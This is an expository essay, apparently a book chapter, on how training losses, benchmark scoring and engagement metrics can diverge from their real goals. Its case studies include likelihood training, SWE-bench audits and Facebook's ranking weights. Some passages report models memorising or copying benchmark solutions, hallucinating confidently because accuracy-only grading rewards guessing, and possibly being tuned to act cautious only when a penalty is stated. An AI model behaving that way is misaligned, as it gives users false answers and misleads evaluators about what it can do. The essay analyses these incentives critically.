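Likelihood training had a serious fault of its own. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched exhaustively for the translation to which a standard network assigned the highest probability. For more than half of the sentences in an English-to-German test, it was the empty translation. This happens partly because a sentence can be translated in many ways, which share the probability between them. A 20-word translation whose words each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of only 0.0008, so an empty output would rank higher if its probability were 0.001. In practice, developers used an approximate search that usually missed the empty translation.

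This result is evidence against choosing the most probable sentence as much as against the training loss. Even a network with accurate probabilities could rank an empty output above each good translation when the good translations together have nearly all the probability, because that probability is divided among many of them. One could instead sample many translations and choose the one most similar to the rest.

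Training on whole sentences did not displace likelihood training at the time, probably in part because it took more work. For each update, the network had to generate several translations word by word. The network also had to translate fairly well before this training began, so developers first trained it on cross-entropy. The extra work raised BLEU scores somewhat, but the value of those gains was uncertain.

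### Where pretraining loss and later performance part

Developers now train language models in stages. They pretrain on a huge body of text with the next-token loss, then usually fine-tune on example answers with the same loss, and often finish with reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss is useful only if it leads to a better final model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they knew the lowest possible loss. After the loss had levelled off near this minimum, further training still improved accuracy on later tasks, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The better models were in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters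 affect it less. Models trained on real text rarely get this close to the minimum, so the result did not show how much this matters in practice.

A model with a lower loss can even be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion version on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. They found that the same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage after longer pretraining, and concluded that fine-tuning also disturbs models more when they have been pretrained for longer. However, OLMo-1B was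 trained on over a hundred times the 20 tokens per parameter that an influential 2022 study recommended, and the larger OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

The number of tokens may not be the main cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that these smaller steps lead a model into a sharper region, where the same change to its parameters does more harm. In the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, fine-tuning began to damage general skills much more just when the pretraining learning rate started to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate can't be the only cause either, since Springer and colleagues saw the same decline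 in very small models that all finished with a learning rate of zero.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by pretraining models with a constant rate. The table compares these models' results with the best result from any decreasing schedule.

| Model size | Pretraining loss | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
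|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

A developer who chose the schedule by its pretraining loss would have rejected the constant rate at both sizes. The 0.3-point advantage is too small to mean much alone, but when Yano and colleagues added a middle stage of training on selected data, a constant rate throughout again came out ahead, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Lower pretraining loss tended to go with better later performance, but the weight decay value with the lowest loss did not always perform best later.

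In other studies, a model's performance in pretraining was a good guide to its later results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes chess models of 5 million to a billion parameters, trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the models' pretraining loss predicted their success on the puzzles well, and a billion-parameter mathematics model followed the same pattern. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), versions of a model that more often found a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts also did better after reinforcement learning.

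These findings are compatible if the loss is a good guide within one training recipe but a poorer one between recipes. The chess study compared models made in the same way, whereas Yano and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. PSNR and BLEU likewise worked best for comparing similar systems. The type of later training probably matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also reports that fine-tuning on example answers lowered scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The evidence of harm from long pretraining comes mostly from fine-tuning on examples.

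The loss is an average, which can hide the rare failures that matter in later stages. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and one in a million on the tenth, while model B gives it 0.2 on every question:

| | Average cross-entropy | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.48 | 81% | 90% |
| Model B | 1.61 | 20% | Over 99.9% |

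Model A has the lower loss and is far better on a single attempt. But if a program can check the answers, 50 attempts with model B will solve nearly every question, while A will keep failing on a tenth of them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the relevant property coverage. A model has poor coverage if it often gives a good response less than 1/N of its probability in the training data, where N is the number of attempts.

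In Chen and colleagues' experiments on small graph puzzles, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They do not recommend abandoning next-token training, however. They prove that it tends to produce good coverage sooner than the cross-entropy would suggest, if the model can represent the true distribution and the training data include good answers. They propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament designed to measure coverage, instead of taking the one with the lowest loss.

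### Why developers keep the loss and correct the model later

A developer who wants correct solutions to mathematical problems could, in principle, skip pretraining and reward only correct solutions. But an untrained network produces random tokens and would almost never be rewarded. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 64 attempts, this is 96% for p = 0.05 but only 0.006% for p = 0.000001. Next-token training raises p enough for the model to learn from rewards. It also works without a way to check answers, so developers can use all kinds of text and adapt the resulting model to many purposes. Reusing the model this way is valuable because, as Yano and colleagues note, pretraining usually takes far more computation than the other stages.

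Some researchers have altered the loss itself. Wu and colleagues, mostly at Tencent, changed the reward in their version of cross-entropy to make models put either more or less probability on the correct token. They pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. All versions reached a similar perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, though, the versions that concentrated probability more did better than those that spread it out, contrary to the common view that variety helps a model to explore. However, the altered loss is no longer exactly a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimised it would assign probabilities slightly different from the true ones.

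*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the next-token loss and changes the training data. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the model then trains on its own correct solutions. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each correct solution gets a weight of 4 and each wrong one a weight of zero, so that a hard problem counts as much as an easy one. The paper shows that this amounts to a form of reinforcement learning, so a developer can mix these solutions with ordinary text in a single run instead of training in separate stages. In a test on reasoning puzzles with a small model (124 million parameters), mixing the data gave higher accuracy for the same total computation. The loss still rewards imitation, but the model now imitates solutions that have passed a check, which brings training closer to the goal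 wherever a reliable check exists.

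## Competition on shared benchmarks: grading by accuracy alone

Most of the leading benchmarks for language models, the shared tests on which developers compare their systems, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. But people who rely on the answers would often prefer an admission of uncertainty to a confident error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rule helps explain why models still produce hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, despite years of work to reduce them.

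"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' factual errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but a developer who competes on accuracy has little reason to do so.

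### Why guessing wins

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model's expected score for answering is the probability that its best guess is right, and its score for declining is zero. A birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right. The result also applies to models that can search the web, since a search sometimes finds nothing useful.

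OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below shows their scores with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

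The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy than the newer one but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model would match o4-mini's accuracy if it guessed on every question it declined and got one in 26 of those guesses right. A developer who trains a model to abstain therefore loses rank on an accuracy leaderboard, even if the model has learned as many facts as its rivals. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the order of these two models.

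### Ten influential evaluations

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations to see how the main leaderboards treat uncertainty. Five came from the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and six from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models until 2025; three appear on both. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

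| Where the evaluation came from | Evaluations | Credit for admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaderboards | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval | None |
| HELM only | Omni-MATH | None |
| HELM only | WildBench | Partial |
| Open LLM Leaderboard only | BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
| Added separately | SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam | None |

In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under the model's instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

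Kalai and colleagues chose these evaluations for their influence, so the table does not show how common such grading is among all benchmarks. HELM's larger collection includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its main figure, but it also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

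Researchers have published many tests for hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues think another one would have little effect. For example, suppose a model is unsure about 20% of the questions on each of ten accuracy benchmarks, and a quarter of its guesses would be right. Guessing raises its score by 5 points on each. On an eleventh test, which deducts one point for each error, guessing gains 5 points and loses 15. Averaged over the eleven tests, guessing still adds 3.6 points. Abstaining would produce a higher average only if the developer gave the eleventh test more than five times the weight of each of the others.

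Adding a single test can correct a fault if the correction doesn't lower the model's other scores. For example, a developer can measure how often a model opens its replies with "Certainly" and train it to stop, with little effect on its other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every accuracy benchmark that contains questions it might have guessed correctly.

### Charging for wrong answers

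Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, compared with +0.3 under plain accuracy.

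| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0 (plain accuracy) | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT, and some tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, each developer has to choose between more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and models built on different choices are hard to rank. With a stated threshold, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. An examiner can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds,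 without requiring the model to give its confidence as a number.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers would also remove much of the developer's dilemma. A translation researcher could escape the lock-in around BLEU by reporting two metrics for one system. But a model that always declines when unsure will do so on every benchmark, including those that give no credit for declining. A model that adapts to the stated penalty could compete on both old and new leaderboards.

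### Objections to the penalty

A stated threshold is easy to game. A developer could train a model to be careful whenever the prompt mentions a penalty and to guess otherwise. Since ordinary users do not mention penalties, a good score would show that the model can abstain, but not that it does so in normal use. A later version of the paper, published in Nature and announced under its new title in Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, includes experiments that bear on this objection. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describe an "open rubric" condition, in which the prompt states the scoring system, and a "closed rubric" condition, in which it contains only the question. The closed-rubric answers cannot depend on the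 penalty, so the researchers collect them once and rescore them for each penalty. The difference between the two conditions measures how much a model's caution depends on being told the scoring system.

The rule also assumes that a model can act on its own uncertainty. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions in their test either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. They calculated whether each model leaned towards answering or declining from the scores it gave to possible first words of its reply. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions,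 with averages for individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on activity inside the models. The classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding when to answer than the models' own lean. The models therefore contained useful information about uncertainty that their answers did not reflect. This suggests that they could abstain at a better rate without learning more facts. The study did not vary how the models were trained, so it does not show whether accuracy grading caused the failure.

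Other researchers doubt that grading is the main problem. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list grading as one of four sources of hallucination, along with gaps in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and limits from the theory of computation. They prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate, there is a question-answering task on which every model fails at least once. However, they count any response other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Their proof shows that no model can answer everything, but not that a model has to state falsehoods. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its post, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

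In some tasks an error does almost no harm. If a program can check a proposed proof, a wrong guess wastes only computing time, so plain accuracy over many attempts is a reasonable score. A wrong guess in a medical summary, however, could harm a patient. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in use, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds instead.

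High thresholds can also favour a model that answers hardly any questions. With a penalty of one point, a program that declined every question would score 0 on SimpleQA, higher than both OpenAI models in the table. Hallucination rates have a similar weakness. *Kimi K3's benchmarks and hallucinations*, a post by the data-labelling company Kili Technology, describes a rate that divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct. Cohere's Command A+ has a low rate of 14%, but it answers only 9% of the questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to about 13% and declines or only partly answers the other 78%.

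The central claim, that leaderboards make developers train models to guess, is based on an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not observe a developer rejecting a more careful model, and OpenAI's own example shows that the pressure has limits, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose newer model does much better under the scoring they propose. That does not affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to want evidence from other companies' models.

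### Whether developers have adopted penalties

Some prominent evaluations now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer, which is equivalent to t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis later added the test to its composite Intelligence Index. Including it there is closer to Kalai and colleagues' proposal than publishing a separate hallucination leaderboard would be.

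A model can do poorly on tests that measure hallucination and still do well on other benchmarks. Kili Technology reports that Kimi K3, a 2026 model with strong benchmark results, had a hallucination rate of 51%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it did not get right and declined or partly answered the rest.

OpenAI has not required the coding benchmarks it recommends to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues named SWE-bench as a benchmark that should adopt confidence targets. When OpenAI abandoned a version of SWE-bench five months later, it cited reasons other than the lack of penalties and recommended a successor that also grades each attempt as a pass or a failure.

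### What ends a benchmark's use

Benchmarks for language models often last only a few years. A common reason is saturation, where the leading models' scores are so close together, usually near the top of the scale, that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test data private did not reduce the likelihood. Expert-built benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones.

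SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each problem pairs a report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 public Python projects with tests taken from the project's own fix. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and its solution counts only if every test passes. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed. Three engineers checked each problem, and those with serious faults were filtered out. Developers soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models.

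By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
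- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. The original fix for one mathematics problem had dealt with three faults, but the model received a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

These figures come from problems chosen because a model struggled with them, so they do not apply to the whole benchmark. They imply that about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty, plus any among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

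GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the problem had not stated. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems, which indicates that they had seen the material in training. The audit includes no estimate of how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

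The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation, made about five months earlier. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them under a researcher's supervision, while five engineers independently reviewed each task. The agents' review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall.

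The best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some passes may have come from tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Broken tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so subtracting the broken tasks is not enough to correct the scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

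Reproducing a benchmark score does not reveal defects in the benchmark's grading. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how its researchers checked their set-up by reproducing the result OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Matching results show that the two laboratories ran the test in the same way, but both may be marking correct solutions wrong.

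### When the auditor is also a competitor

OpenAI sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks, so it had an interest in which one the industry used. It also selected problems for the first audit from those its own model failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it would miss tests that accept bad ones. An independent organisation might also have sampled problems that models passed.

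There are also reasons to take the audits seriously. OpenAI published examples that any programmer can check, reported contamination in its own model, and later withdrew one of its own recommendations. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own tests of models. It had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, lower than the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit. The gap may partly reflect different definitions of a faulty problem.

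OpenAI wants future benchmarks to use private tasks written by experts, which would make it harder for models to memorise solutions. Akhtar and colleagues' finding suggests that privacy alone will not make a benchmark last longer. The two views are compatible, because a hidden test can prevent memorisation and still saturate as models improve.

The SWE-bench audits concern construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that fails a problem because it chose a different function name may still be good at programming. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, which matters when scores are close. With 500 problems and a score near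 80%, the margin of error from the choice of problems alone is about 3.5 points either way, so a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified means little unless the models' results on individual problems show a clear pattern.

Saturation seems to end a benchmark's use more reliably than poor validity does. Most of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were there from the start, but OpenAI published its audit of them only after progress on the benchmark had slowed. While a benchmark separates the leaders, at least one developer benefits from reporting its score. Once all the scores are nearly the same, no developer can use them to show a lead, and all have a reason to look for another benchmark. Rewarding guesses doesn't create this problem, because models that guess can still be ranked. This may be why developers have replaced the questions several times but mostly kept the right-or-wrong grading.

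## Goals that are slow to measure: user engagement and human approval

A company that runs a news feed or chatbot wants its users to be better off for using the service, or at least to still be using it next year. These results take far longer to check than a benchmark answer, which developers can mark within seconds because someone has already written down the correct one. The company's engineers instead use what people do within seconds or days, such as clicking, replying or giving a thumbs-up.

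### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. For each candidate item, it estimates the probability that the user will take actions such as clicking, replying or continuing to watch. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and shows the items with the highest totals first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of action in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

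Internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public the company's weights for the first half of 2018. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a comment of some length 30. The table applies three of these weights to two imaginary posts.

| Predicted action | Points | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
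|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% | 6% |
| Long comment | 30 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected points | | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The political post comes first, mainly because a few more readers will argue under it. Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were. If they only belonged to the same group, the multiplier was 0.5, so the political post would score 0.63 and still rank above the photo. If they were strangers, the multiplier was 0.3, so the post would score 0.38 and rank below the photo. Real rankings often have hundreds of further terms.

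The sum contains no term for whether a post does the reader any good. The prediction models learn from records of past behaviour, and Facebook records every like but not whether a post benefited the reader. It can see whether a user is still active a year later, but by then she has seen thousands of posts, and nobody can tell which of them made her stay. Engineers can still consider long-term effects when they choose the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, who had no agreed method for doing this. Experiments can cover only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and records of ordinary use are misleading because heavy and light users differ in ways that engineers cannot observe.

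### Why retention takes millions of users

Platforms evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one. If the outcome is a yes or no for each user, each version needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

users, where p is the usual rate and δ is the change the engineers want to be able to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change.

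| Change to detect | Users per version |
|---|---|
| Share who click rises from 10% to 10.5% | 57,600 |
| Share who stay rises from 80% to 80.5% | 102,400 |
| Share who stay rises from 80% to 80.1% | 2,560,000 |

Detecting a change in retention (the share of users who stay) takes less than twice as many users as detecting a change of the same size in clicks. But retention seldom changes as much as clicks do, and detecting a change one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many users. Chou (2026), writing from Netflix in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, says that most product changes, such as a new recommendation algorithm, affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Such effects can still matter commercially, since a change of 0.1 percentage points on a service with 100 million subscribers is 100,000 people.

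Retention is also slow to measure, since measuring six-month retention takes at least six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for three days to three months each. They cannot run every experiment on millions of users for six months, so they make decisions by extrapolating from early measures.

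When a test measures both retention and a quicker proxy, Chou proposes basing the decision on a weighted average of the two. Retention gets more weight the more users the test has, and the proxy gets more weight the better it tracked retention in past experiments. The better its proxy, therefore, the more a company should favor many small tests over a few large ones.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

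Economists face the same delay when they study schools or job training. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. Suppose a school district tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. In older records, the chance of graduating rises by 0.3 percentage points with each extra point in mathematics and by 0.5 with each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 percentage points.

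This prediction assumes that smaller classes affect graduation only through the two test scores, an assumption called surrogacy. If smaller classes also make pupils more persistent, and persistence helps pupils graduate whatever their scores, the index misses part of the benefit. The relationship between scores and graduation in the older records must also hold for the pupils in the experiment. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check surrogacy until they have long-term results for people whose treatment they know.

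Athey and colleagues had long-term results for a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the later outcomes for one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. Using six quarters of data, they estimated an effect close to the one the full experiment had measured over nine years, and their estimate had a 35% smaller standard error. They tested only one programme, and they want researchers to build a library of indices that have passed such tests.

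Surrogacy can easily fail for a recommender. People who click a lot also tend to stay, partly because they have more free time. Misleading headlines raise clicks, so an index built from such records would predict that these headlines improve retention, even though they may drive readers away.

Netflix has tested how often this kind of prediction leads to the wrong decision. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 200 of the company's past experiments, with 1,098 new versions, and predicted the average outcome over 63 days from the first 14. They report that the prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also passed on the full measurement. These made up 65% of all the versions that passed on the full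 measurement. None of the versions it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect on the full measurement, and a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The prediction was "no effect" for about 86.5% of versions, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% and agreed on at most 92.5%. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case for short tests. A company that finds 65% of its winners needs about 53% more experiments to find as many as before, and cutting the test from two months to two weeks makes room for up to four times as many experiments.

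Netflix later used its archive of past tests to choose and adopt a better proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company's researchers compared the new proxy with the old one on 123 of those tests, estimating how much the long-term metric would have improved if Netflix had launched whatever each proxy favoured.

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought it rare for a change to look good in the short run and prove harmful later, or the reverse. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a significant result had reversed. But the known exceptions include changes to the quality of content:

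- Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was lower than other users'.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months.
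- Facebook sent one group only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

Reversals may also be more common than the workshop's participants believe. Companies tend to stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so a change that sharply reduces engagement in the first weeks seldom runs long enough to show a later benefit. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, published in 2025, in which the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

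A proxy that worked in past experiments can fail once product teams design changes to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. *When Proxy Metrics Break* (Schultzberg, 2026), a post on the site where Spotify sells its testing software, describes teams that raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved. In Schultzberg's example, better song recommendations lead to more likes because people enjoy the music, but a larger like button produces likes that mean less. Companies also often judge teams by the quarter, he writes, so a team may have won praise and moved on before the long-term figures are available. Schultzberg gives no details of the experiments, so his account illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common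 it is.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook introduced the point system described above to measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It did so partly to correct an earlier proxy, time spent on the news feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said the company was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend" on it and undervaluing contact with other people. The company was also worried that users were commenting and sharing less.

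Facebook staff chose the weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to see how many more posts people then wrote. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflected how much further activity comments generated. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave emoji reactions five points because choosing one took an extra step and suggested that the post had made a stronger impression than a like would.

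MSI succeeded by the company's usual measures. An internal note from November 2019 credited it with increases in daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018, although it had reduced daily use on Android phones in India. There was much less evidence that it benefited users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which MSI raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

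Other internal findings were more worrying. In November 2018 a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and found the same pattern for 13 other publishers and sites. An April 2019 note described complaints from European political parties that the new ranking rewarded provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal on another internal conclusion, that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

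These findings do not prove that MSI made content on Facebook angrier. A provocative article may attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking, and political parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative campaigns. An A/B test could not have settled the question either. If publishers respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, users in the comparison group see those posts too, so the difference between the groups does not include the harm. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

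Press coverage focused on the five points for the "angry" reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all the new emoji had the same weight, so Facebook had not singled out anger for reward. The company later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and, in September 2020, announced that it would be worth zero. The proposal for that change mentions a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

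### What Twitter users said they wanted

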